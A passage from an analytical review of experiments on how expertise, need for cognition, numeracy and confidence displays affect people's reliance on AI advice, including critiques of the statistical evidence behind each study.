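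A direct test would be to teach a random half of the lay participants to recognise melanoma, then give everyone the same advice. Xu and colleagues gave all their lay participants a short tutorial, so their results cannot isolate the effect of teaching.

The physicians in this study were also general doctors rather than skin specialists, and had practiced for six years on average. The statistical analysis of the physicians includes an "under 18" age band, which suggests that at least one person gave the wrong age or profession.

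### Other professionals

Specialists may benefit from explanations more than general doctors do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists achieved a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. Balanced accuracy averages the share of diseased cases a person catches and the share of healthy ones they clear, so that a common diagnosis doesn't dominate the score. The 2.8-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests that experts can do better with an explanation than with a prediction alone. In the melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians gained less than a point from seeing an explanation. Results also varied a good deal among the 76 dermatologists. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, although some of those changes must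 be noise.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with physicians from other fields in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. All the advice was correct, and some physicians also saw annotations marking the relevant part of the image. Annotated advice helped the non-radiologists considerably, and more than it helped the radiologists. But a physician who accepted all the advice without checking it would have gotten a perfect score, so the study can't distinguish whether annotations helped non-specialists check the advice or just made them more trusting.

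Wrong AI advice can mislead professionals too. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice in a personnel selection task* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Wrong advice consistently made people's decisions worse, and heatmaps or charts did little to help them reject it. Working in human resources did not give the employees the resilience to wrong advice that Xu and colleagues attribute to physicians.

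Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to judge 504 videos of lesions from real colonoscopies, with and without AI. The endoscopists could partly tell good advice from bad, as right advice multiplied the odds that they would give the AI's diagnosis by about 3.5, compared with about 1.9 for wrong advice. The experts distinguished right advice from wrong less well than the non-experts did. This is the reverse of what the verification account predicts, though 21 people are too few for a firm conclusion. The non-experts were also practising endoscopists, with far more relevant training than a member of the public.

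An AI's explanation can be wrong even when its advice is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 136 people with different levels of expertise identified birds. Some of them saw faulty explanations for correct advice. Both the faulty explanations and people's expertise affected how much they relied on the AI. This makes experts harder to score, because an expert who notices that an explanation is nonsense has good reason to doubt the advice, but rejecting it counts as an error if the advice was right.

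Skilled people can also reject good advice because other advice appears to confirm their own mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams. Each team answered questions, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems. Teams missed correct AI answers 3.9% of the time, and wrong ones misled them 1.7% of the time. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, teams missed the correct AI answer 64.5% of the time. The strongest teams were particularly prone to this error.

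Explanations sometimes helped the trivia players. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they also trusted explanations for superficial features, such as quotations, rather than for qualities associated with correct answers, such as coherent reasoning. The tournament included no novices, so it is unclear whether inexperienced players would have done worse.

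### Confidence cues and self-rated knowledge

Two experiments tested signals of the AI's confidence instead of explanations, and measured expertise by asking people how much they knew.

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify 19 plants and 13 animals from photographs. For each photograph, people chose from six names, then saw the AI's ranking of those names and chose again. Half of the people, selected at random, also saw the probability the AI gave each name, shown as a number and a coloured bar. Participants used six-point scales to rate how well they could identify plants and animals.

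People were right 36% of the time alone, 52% with the ranking and 57% with the ranking and probabilities. Adding the probabilities clearly improved accuracy for plants (by 8 points), which most participants knew little about, but the 4-point improvement for animals could be chance. Within each category, the improvement did not depend on how much knowledge people claimed, so the larger improvement for plants may not mean that probabilities help novices most. The plant results also can't show whether probabilities help experts, because nobody who saw probabilities claimed to know plants well.

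Self-rated knowledge was related to confidence, however. With animals, each extra point of self-rated knowledge went with about 6 points more confidence when people saw only the ranking, and about 2 points more when they also saw probabilities. Seeing probabilities raised confidence by about 12 points at the bottom of the knowledge scale and lowered it by about 8 at the top. This brought people's confidence closer to their results, because those who claimed to know a lot about animals were hardly more accurate than the rest once everyone had AI advice.

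It is less clear that the probabilities helped anyone reject bad suggestions. The AI's top choice was right for 19 of the 32 photographs, so people could have scored 59% by always picking it. Those who saw probabilities averaged 57%, a score they could have reached by following the top choice more often. Participants rated their knowledge after the task, so their impression of how they had done might have influenced the rating.

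An AI can also signal low confidence by giving no advice, which researchers call *abstention*. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants first rated their own financial skills, and the researchers classed the top 30% as experts. The researchers told one randomly assigned group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input to be beneficial, and this group saw "No advice available" for two of the decisions. The other group got advice for all eight.

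The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| Recommendations accepted | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more receptive to later advice. It may have made the others less receptive, but that drop could be due to chance. The two effects differed by about 20 points, a statistically significant interaction. This difference depended on how expert people felt, since the interaction disappeared when the researchers replaced self-rated expertise with how accurately people had answered.

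Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, because they have to weigh every recommendation against it. In the group that always received advice, self-rated experts who had chosen a poor option accepted the AI's correction 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Acceptance did not decline among self-rated experts in the group where the AI sometimes abstained. They also reported less mental effort than those who always received advice (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But this lower effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the increase must have other causes.

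Abstention was random in this experiment, although participants had been told otherwise, so an abstention did not indicate that the AI might be wrong. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. If a person had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other, so rejecting the advice did no harm. The experiment therefore measures willingness to accept advice and provides little evidence on whether abstention helps experts catch errors. Encouragingly, an exploratory analysis found that abstention improved the final accuracy of self-rated experts relative to everyone else.

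Self-rated expertise was a poor measure of skill in both experiments, and also among the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study. Physicians who called themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease were 13.7 points more confident in their diagnoses than the others but only 4.3 points more accurate, and the accuracy difference could be due to chance. Self-ratings can still help predict who will turn down advice, but they should not be used to decide who can safely do without it.

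### Do novices overrely and experts underrely?

According to Wolczynski and colleagues' summary of earlier research, experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices tend to follow even poor advice. The experiments above only partly support this.

| Study | More expert people | Less expert people | Does it fit the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, physicians and public | Missed much right advice | Followed much wrong advice | Yes, but the tasks differed |
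| Xu and colleagues, physicians and students | Relied on the AI less | Relied on the AI more | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues | Gained less from annotations | Gained more from annotations | Cannot test overreliance, as all advice was right |
| Cecil and colleagues | Followed wrong advice | Followed wrong advice | Not for the experts |
| Reverberi and colleagues | Separated right from wrong advice less well | Separated it better | The summary makes no prediction |
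| *AI, Take the Wheel* | Missed right answers more often than wrong ones misled them | None took part | Yes for the experts |
| Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues | Probabilities helped accuracy no less | Probabilities helped accuracy no more | No sign of a difference |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | Accepted about half as much advice | Accepted most advice | Yes for the experts, but all advice was sound |

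Experts often accept less advice than novices, but whether this counts as underreliance depends on how accurate they and the AI are. For example, if a physician is right in 11.5% of cases, an AI is right in 79%, and their errors are independent, then only the AI will be right in about 70% of cases and only the physician in about 2%. The physician therefore has many chances to underrely by rejecting correct advice, and few to overrely by giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. An expert who is more accurate than the AI has more chances to overrely than to underrely. Someone who simply counts each kind of mistake would therefore conclude that the physician is too reluctant to take advice and the more accurate expert too willing, even if both respond to advice in exactly the same way.

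The summary also describes only how much advice people accept, not how well they choose which advice to accept. Experts do not necessarily choose better, since the more experienced doctors among the endoscopists were worse at telling when the AI was right.

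## Experiments that sort users by need for cognition

People who know enough to catch an AI's mistake may still not bother to look for it. Those high in need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, should be more likely to look. The best-known evidence that this trait also predicts who benefits from changes to AI advice is an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Later experiments have mostly failed to find the same pattern, and the original evidence is weaker than it first appears.

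### Taking the carbohydrates out of a meal

Buçinca and colleagues analysed answers from 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing the ingredient and its replacement from about ten options each. Someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time, and both that ingredient and the best replacement about 1% of the time.

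The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something already low in them. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. An attentive user could catch a mistake by noticing that, say, the rice on the plate was missing from the list of ingredients.

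Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three others used *cognitive forcing*, making people think before they accept advice. In one, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they gave their own answer first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. There was also a version with no AI. Each participant used two designs chosen at random and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12.

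| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the carbohydrate source, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Fully correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Fully correct, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing helped people considerably when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which works best.

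Forcing did not raise overall accuracy, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases participants found the carbohydrate source about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% with plain explanations. With an AI that is right three times in four, this 5-point loss nearly cancels the 19-point gain when the AI is wrong. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy.

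### Did high scorers gain more?

Buçinca and colleagues asked whether forcing might cause *intervention-generated inequality*, a gap that widens because a measure helps the better-off group more. They gave participants four questions from the need for cognition scale and split them at the median score. High scorers were already much better at the task, getting 44% of their answers fully correct compared with 23% for low scorers.

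The table shows what each group did when the AI was wrong. The last three rows concern only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| AI wrong | High scorers, plain → forcing | Low scorers, plain → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Made a different mistake | 16% → 15% | 38% → 39% |

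The paper concludes that forcing benefited high scorers more. Its main reason is that the rise in fully correct answers was statistically significant for high scorers but not for low scorers. But one rise can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't report a test of the interaction, which would compare the two rises directly.

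The published standard errors allow a rough version of that test. Fully correct answers rose by 9 points among high scorers and 3 among low scorers, a difference of 6 points with a standard error of about 4 and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 14. For finding the carbohydrate source, the rises were 21 and 17 points, a difference of 4 points with a standard error of about 8 and an interval from about −12 to 20. High scorers may therefore have gained a good deal more than low scorers, or they may not have gained more.

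This calculation is approximate because it doesn't account for the fact that the same person could answer under both plain and forcing designs. The overlap probably matters little here, because the paper's significance tests do account for it, and working backwards from them gives almost the same errors.

Even if the 6-point difference is real, it may have little to do with how people treated the AI. High scorers may simply have been better at choosing food. Both groups became much better at finding the carbohydrate source, the step where they had to notice the AI's mistake. High scorers did better at the next step, choosing a replacement. With forcing, they found the source on 29% of these meals and gave a fully correct answer on 11%, so once they had the right ingredient, they chose the best replacement about 38% of the time, compared with about 23% for low scorers. The AI's suggestions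 couldn't help at this step because they were replacements for the wrong ingredient.

With plain explanations, people who scored low on need for cognition followed the AI's wrong suggestion on 50% of meals, compared with 77% for high scorers. Dual-process theory would suggest the opposite, because it leads one to expect people who dislike thinking to accept the AI's suggestion. Low scorers were wrong about as often as high scorers, but fewer of their mistakes came from following the AI. Cognitive forcing made both groups follow wrong suggestions about a quarter less often.

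Carelessness could produce this pattern, since someone who clicks at random will rarely pick the same ingredient as the AI. Buçinca and colleagues removed 49 people who had chosen an ingredient that wasn't on the plate in more than 55% of their answers, but a person who did this half the time would have stayed in. Random clicking on the questionnaire would also tend to produce a middling need for cognition score, which falls in the lower half if most people say they enjoy thinking. Some of the low scorers may therefore have been people who were answering carelessly.

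Another weakness is that participants filled in the questionnaire after their first block of meals, so a tiring or confusing block could have affected how much they said they enjoyed hard thinking.

High scorers liked forcing less than plain explanations, even though they supposedly gained the most from it. Their average trust in the AI was 3.56 out of 5 with forcing and 3.89 without, and they were less keen to use a system with forcing often. Low scorers' average trust was 3.93 in both cases, and they had no clear preference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that designers could therefore use stricter forcing with low scorers, who might tolerate it. This is worth testing, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work.

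### Finding the way out of a maze

In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to get people to check an AI's answers by making the check easier rather than forcing it. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route visibly went through a wall.

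The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but had no clear effect in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. This is roughly what the cost-benefit account predicts. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was more work to follow, and people who got it overrelied about as much as those who saw no explanation. In one group of 15 people, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the AI's wrong answers.

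Two further studies tested the role of effort and reward. In one, 114 people overrelied less on the AI when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned one cent. In the other, 76 people could accept lower pay to see the AI's explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. This suggests that people value explanations that save them work.

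Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured need for cognition, with six questions. They predicted in advance that it would change the effect of the highlighted route in the largest mazes. They reasoned that high scorers would check the AI's answer with or without a route, so the route should make more difference to low scorers. Buçinca and colleagues had thought high scorers would probably benefit more from cognitive forcing. The two predictions are compatible because forcing demands extra effort, which high scorers may be more willing to give, while a highlighted route reduces the effort needed.

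The 170 people who worked on the largest mazes showed no clear interaction. The estimate was 0.35 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval −0.76 to 1.49). The average effect of the route on the same scale was 1.74, so the data are still consistent with a substantial difference between high and low scorers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes may have been so hard that most people overrelied on the AI regardless of personality.

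In the medium mazes, the route did make less difference to people with higher scores. This fits the original reasoning, but the researchers had planned to test it in the largest mazes and looked at the medium ones afterwards. Checking several sets of mazes makes it more likely that one will show an interaction by chance.

### Judging loans and job applicants

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used a task more like office work. They asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications, each described by 11 facts such as income and credit history. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation: similar applicants, a chart of how much each fact had influenced the prediction, a rule, or examples of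 changes that would have reversed the decision. The AI was right on only five of the eight applications that counted.

Among the 192 people who saw an explanation, the high-scoring and low-scoring halves differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, with an interval from roughly 4 points worse to 6 points better for high scorers. The two halves also found the task about equally hard. The researchers had expected high scorers to be more accurate than low scorers when they had explanations, and to find the task easier.

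High and low scorers both ranked the facts about the applicant as most important to their decisions, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction and confidence last. Cau and Spano had also predicted that low scorers would pay more attention to the AI's prediction and confidence than to the explanation. People's reports of what influenced them are not always accurate, but these rankings give no sign that low scorers ignored the explanations.

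The accuracy result is fairly precise, but it doesn't show who benefits more from explanations, because everyone in the comparison had one. If low scorers would have done worse than high scorers without an explanation, then equal accuracy with one would mean that low scorers had gained more. Testing this would require including the people who saw the AI's advice without an explanation. With 288 people spread over six groups, that group had only about 48 people, or about 24 in each half of the need-for-cognition scores.

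Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had people assess job applicants and gave them AI help only when they asked for it, similar to the button in the meal experiment. High and low scorers did not differ in accuracy or overreliance, and two measures of curiosity made no difference either. High scorers were more confident in their decisions. People who asked for help were less confident, and Cau and Spano suggest that seeking help may undermine confidence, but it seems at least as likely that people ask for help when they are already unsure.

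Every group in the job experiment received explanations on demand. High scorers did no better with this design, but the study cannot show whether the design helped them more than an ordinary display would have.

Some older evidence suggests that it matters whether users have to ask for explanations. As Cau and Spano recount, Millecamp and colleagues (2019) had people build music playlists with a recommendation system. When users had to switch the explanations on, those with low need for cognition became more confident in their playlists and those with high need for cognition became less confident. A 2020 follow-up always displayed the explanations and found no effect of need for cognition on how people perceived them. However, these results concern confidence and opinion, which can't be checked against a right answer because a playlist doesn't have one.

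In a third paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) report the opposite of the meal result. They reanalysed data from the loan and job studies to compare explanations of the individual case, such as a chart of how much each fact had counted, with more general ones, such as rules. The analysis covered 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. Participants who scored low on need for cognition copied the wrong answer less often when they saw the explanation of the individual case, while high scorers copied it more often. The interaction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

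Cau and Spano suggest that high scorers engage more deeply with an explanation and talk themselves into accepting it. The elaboration likelihood model similarly holds that a persuasive argument can mislead a careful reader. However, the result is too fragile to support much theory. The reported rates fall from 28% to 11% among low scorers and rise from 17% to 24% among high scorers. For hiring decisions, the paper's own statistical model implies much higher rates, which fall from about 81% to 62% among low scorers and rise from about 67% to 80% among high scorers. The higher rates look more believable, because 72% of people in the loan study agreed with the AI on its one wrong, low-confidence recommendation.

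The direction is the same in both sets of figures, but the size of the interaction is very uncertain. The estimated odds ratio is 5.2, and the standard error implies an interval from about 1.1 to 25. The paper is also inconsistent about how it treated the trait, mentioning a median split, a continuous score and a comparison of people at the two ends of the scale. The participants had already taken part in the loan and job studies, so this result does not count as a separate test.

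### Scepticism towards ChatGPT

The study with the largest sample measured a different outcome, how sceptical students were of ChatGPT's answers. Researchers at Beijing Normal University recruited 1,000 students for it, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The article reports that a general willingness to think hard mattered more than a wish to find out whether the chatbot's claims on a particular subject were accurate, and likens this to the result of Buçinca and colleagues.

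The resemblance is loose, because a sceptical student may reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Communications of the ACM gives no effect size and does not suggest that the researchers varied the explanations students saw. The study supports the modest claim that people who like thinking are warier of ChatGPT.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | High scorers compared with low scorers |
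|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people | Forcing and plain explanations | Gained about 6 points more in fully correct answers when the AI was wrong (standard error about 4) |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, largest mazes, 170 people | Highlighted route and no explanation | No clear difference in the effect |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, medium mazes, 170 people | Highlighted route and no explanation | Route made less difference (unplanned analysis) |
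| Cau and Spano, loans, 192 people | None, as everyone had an explanation | Accuracy within 1 point |
| Cau and Spano, job applicants | None, as all help was on demand | No difference in accuracy or overreliance |
| Cau and Spano, reanalysis, 133 decisions | Explanations of the case and general ones | Copied wrong advice more with explanations of the case, while low scorers copied it less |
| Beijing Normal University, 1,000 students | None reported | More sceptical of ChatGPT |

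These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different things. None of the later studies in the table repeats the comparison between forcing and plain explanations. High scorers could benefit more under forcing while low scorers benefit more when an explanation is easy to check.

Chance could also explain much of the variation. The original difference of 6 points is about one and a half times its standard error. A true difference of zero would fit the meal experiment fairly well, and it would also fit the planned tests in the maze and loan studies. Researchers from the original team have since reported weaker results. Cau and Spano cite two 2024 papers by Buçinca and other colleagues as signs that need for cognition does not always predict accuracy, learning or reliance on AI.

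If the differences are real, the task is the most plausible explanation. Cau and Spano think that need for cognition may stop mattering when a task is complex and unfamiliar, as lending was to most of their participants. Whether hard thinking can uncover the AI's mistake probably matters more, because an inclination to think should help only when it can. A user can see that rice is missing from a list of ingredients or that a route crosses a wall. But if the facts on the screen suggest the wrong outcome, an ordinary person can't work out by thinking harder whether a particular applicant's loan was approved in the original data.

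This would explain why high scorers did no better with loans, but it doesn't fully explain the mazes, where mistakes were visible and the planned test still found no effect. The highlighted route may have made checking so easy that even low scorers did it. An experiment could test this by giving the same people explanations that are easy, hard and impossible to check.

Differences in the questionnaires are a less convincing explanation. The meal experiment used four questions, and the maze and loan studies used six with almost identical wording. All of these scales are short, so they measure a trait less reliably than long ones and tend to hide real differences.

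Dividing participants at the median need for cognition score treats someone just above the middle like someone at the top. If scores follow a bell curve, this loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants. The cut-off also depends on who took part, so the same person could be a high scorer in one study and a low scorer in another. The practice is still common. In the journal version of the loan study, Cau and Spano list six other papers on AI-assisted decisions that did it, including the original one. Vasconcelos and colleagues used the full range of scores and still found no clear interaction in their planned test.

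### What a measured trait can show

Even if a much larger experiment confirmed the original claim that forcing helps high scorers more, enjoying thought might not be the reason. In the meal experiment, high scorers were nearly twice as likely to give a fully correct answer, so they may have known more about food or taken more care. Either could have helped them use the extra thinking time.

Researchers could narrow this down by measuring how accurate participants are without the AI, then comparing people with high and low need for cognition who are equally accurate. Buçinca and colleagues already collected unaided answers to some of the questions in the forcing design that asked participants to answer first. But equally accurate participants might still differ in education or attention.

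A better approach is to change people's motivation instead of measuring it. The maze study varied the bonus for a correct answer, and people overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was larger. Since every participant worked at both rates of pay, differences in personality cannot explain the result. It is therefore stronger evidence that motivation matters than any comparison between high and low scorers.

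Money and enjoyment are different motives, however, and someone who checks an answer for 50 cents may not check it without pay. A fuller test would compare forcing with plain explanations at both rates of pay. Forcing should have a larger effect at the higher rate if it works only for people who are willing to think, and at the lower rate if it works by making reluctant people think.

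## Experiments on numeracy and confidence formats

Even people who are willing to check an AI's advice need some skill with percentages to use a confidence figure well, so numeracy ought to affect who benefits from one. Few studies have tested this directly. Most of the relevant experiments change how the display presents confidence, for example as a count of cases instead of a percentage, and test whether people then use it better.

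### What to do with "72% confident"

Suppose an AI system labels a mole harmless and adds "72% confident". The user needs to know what this is a percentage of. If the system is calibrated, 72% of the moles it labels harmless with this confidence are harmless. Someone who struggles with percentages might think that the system is right about 72% of moles in general, or that 72% of this mole is healthy. They may also overlook the 28% chance of melanoma.

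The user has to compare the AI's confidence figure with their own chance of being right. But people usually experience their own confidence as a feeling, such as "fairly sure". Turning that feeling into a number is hard for someone with low numeracy, and it can be hard even for a mathematician because it also takes self-knowledge. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they felt least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they felt surest.

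Finally, the user has to decide what to do, and the more likely label isn't always the best guide. With a 28% chance of melanoma, seeing a doctor makes sense if missing a melanoma is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wasted appointment (72 divided by 28). But someone who counts only chances above 50% as a "yes" will stay at home, and someone who takes anything below 100% to mean "the computer doesn't know" will ignore the advice altogether.

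### Why format might matter

The main reason to expect format to matter comes from research on medical tests. *Effects of visualizing statistical information* (Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier, 2015) describes a well-known problem in which 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people, including many doctors, guess far too high.

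The problem is much easier in *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases within one group. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. A person only has to add 80 and 950 to find that 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer. With percentages, they have to multiply 80% by 1% and 9.6% by 99%, add the results, and then divide the first result by the sum.

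According to Binder and colleagues, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage raised the share of correct answers from between 10% and 20% to about 50% by rewriting 15 probability problems with natural frequencies. Binder and colleagues saw an even larger relative improvement among 259 German students aged 16 to 18, who solved 42% of problems with natural frequencies and 5% with percentages. Some problems came with a table or tree diagram. When problems had neither, the students solved 26% with natural frequencies and 2% with percentages.

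These effects are large, but they may not carry over to AI confidence. Natural frequencies help because they simplify a calculation, and a calibrated AI has already done that calculation. "72% confident" is like the 7.8% that people have to work out from three other percentages in the screening problem. Rewriting it as "72 out of 100" may clarify what the figure counts, but it doesn't make any calculation easier.

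Presenting a risk in a different format can also change how large it seems without making people better informed. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,520 people in the UK for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*. They concluded that a risk seems higher as a count out of 10,000 than as a percentage, though the effects of format were generally small. If this also holds for AI errors, showing them as counts might make people warier of both correct and incorrect advice.

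### Four displays for the same moles

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested several formats in a task that involved judging skin lesions. They taught five warning signs of skin cancer to 50 people, mostly young and well educated, who had no training in diagnosing it. Each person judged 15 photographs, three of melanomas and 12 of harmless moles, then saw the AI's label and could change their answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15.

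The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The first had no confidence figure, and the second showed the AI's raw score, such as "AI Confidence: 82" for one mole. These scores were too high, averaging 88% for an AI that was right 80% of the time. The third showed a calibrated figure, which was "AI Confidence: 72" for the same mole. The fourth gave the calibrated figure as counts: in 100 samples like this one, the AI "would predict 72 to be benign", and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

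| Display | Times the person and AI disagreed | Did people switch more when the AI's confidence was higher? | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 76 | No | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | 91 | No | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | 105 | No | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | 103 | Yes | 12 of 21 |

How readily people switched varied with the AI's confidence only when they saw the frequency display. With either percentage display, they switched about as readily at low confidence as at high. The difference is large and not obviously due to chance, but only about a dozen people saw each display, so a few attentive participants could have produced much of it.

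No format clearly reduced overreliance. People switched to wrong advice 57% of the time when they saw the frequency display and 44% when they saw no figure. If each decision is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 points lower with frequencies to 44 points higher, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

The AI was also highly confident in its worst mistake, labelling a melanoma harmless with a raw score of 94%, or roughly 85% after calibration. The share of participants who correctly called this mole cancer fell from 86% before they saw the AI's advice to 46% afterwards. This photograph accounted for half of all the opportunities to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Participants who relied on the confidence figure would have been especially likely to follow the AI here.

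Across all four displays, participants did not distinguish right advice from wrong. The published counts imply that when they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its advice 53% of the time, whether it was right (154 of 289 cases) or wrong (46 of 86). Switching still raised their accuracy from 53% to 67%, because the AI was right far more often than they were, but they would have scored 80% by copying every AI label.

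The task also gave people little reason to use the confidence figure. Someone who is right only 53% of the time should follow a calibrated AI whenever its confidence is above 53%, which was true for nearly every mole in the experiment. Switching more at high confidence shows that people took in the figure, but not that they made better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, similarly found that showing confidence brought people's trust closer to the AI's confidence but did not make their decisions more accurate, possibly because they had too little knowledge that the AI lacked.

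The frequency display may have had a more useful effect on people's confidence in their own judgment. When a person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, the person's confidence rose by about 13 points with no AI confidence figure and 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency display. This drop could be useful because a patient who keeps some doubt may still see a doctor. But most of these cases involved one harmless mole that both the AI and 88% of participants mistook for cancer. The AI's raw confidence on it was 64%, its lowest in the experiment, so a display that conveyed low confidence was unusually likely to help.

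### Is "51 of the 72" the same as 72%?

The percentage and frequency displays differed in content as well as format. To convert a confidence of *q* into counts, Cao and colleagues assumed that the AI would label a share *q* of 100 similar moles benign, and that a share *q* of those labels would be right. With *q* at 0.72, the AI would label 72 moles benign and be right about 72 × 0.72, or 51.84, of them, which the display showed as 51.

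This sentence describes an AI that chooses each label at random, in proportion to its probability. An ordinary classifier always picks the more likely label, so if it gave each of 100 moles a 72% chance of being benign, it would label all 100 benign and be correct on 72. The random version would label 72 benign and 28 melanoma. It would be correct on about 52 of the first group and 8 of the second, or 60 in total. The sentence therefore describes a less accurate system than the one participants were using.

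How a reader interprets the frequency display depends on their arithmetic. Dividing 51 by 72 gives 71%, almost the same as the percentage display, but a reader who notices only the 51 and the 100 may conclude that the AI is right about half the time. People with low numeracy seem more likely to make this mistake, so the frequency display could mislead the people it should help, but nobody has tested this.

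The wording also exaggerates differences in confidence. When *q* rises from 60% to 95%, a percentage display rises by 35 points, but the last count in the frequency display rises by 54, from 36 to 90. This alone might make switching track confidence more closely. The frequency sentence also stated what the figure counted, while people who saw "AI Confidence: 72" had to work that out themselves. So the result shows that this sentence had an effect, but not that frequencies work better than percentages. A cleaner test would compare "Of 100 moles like this that the AI labels benign, 72 are benign" with the same sentence using a percentage.

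Participants rated their understanding of the frequency display at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the calibrated percentage and 3.3 for the raw percentage. These differences could be due to chance.

### Familiarity with statistics

In the skin lesion experiment, some people never switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, and some always did. Cao and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people who rated themselves more familiar with probability and statistics switched more. Each extra point on the familiarity scale multiplied the odds of switching by 2.27 (interval 1.22 to 4.23), which would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 69%.

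Cao and colleagues suggest that people who know little about statistics may have trouble interpreting the AI's confidence, and so ignore or misuse it. If that were the reason, familiarity with statistics should matter only for people who saw a confidence figure. But the analysis combined all four groups, including the one that saw no figure, and did not test whether familiarity mattered more with some displays than with others. It also started with nine possible predictors and discarded the weakest, which tends to make the remaining ones look stronger than they are.

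Switching more often was usually a good idea here, because the AI was right in 77% of disagreements. But the analysis doesn't show that people familiar with statistics were better at choosing when to switch. They may just have been more comfortable taking advice from computers.

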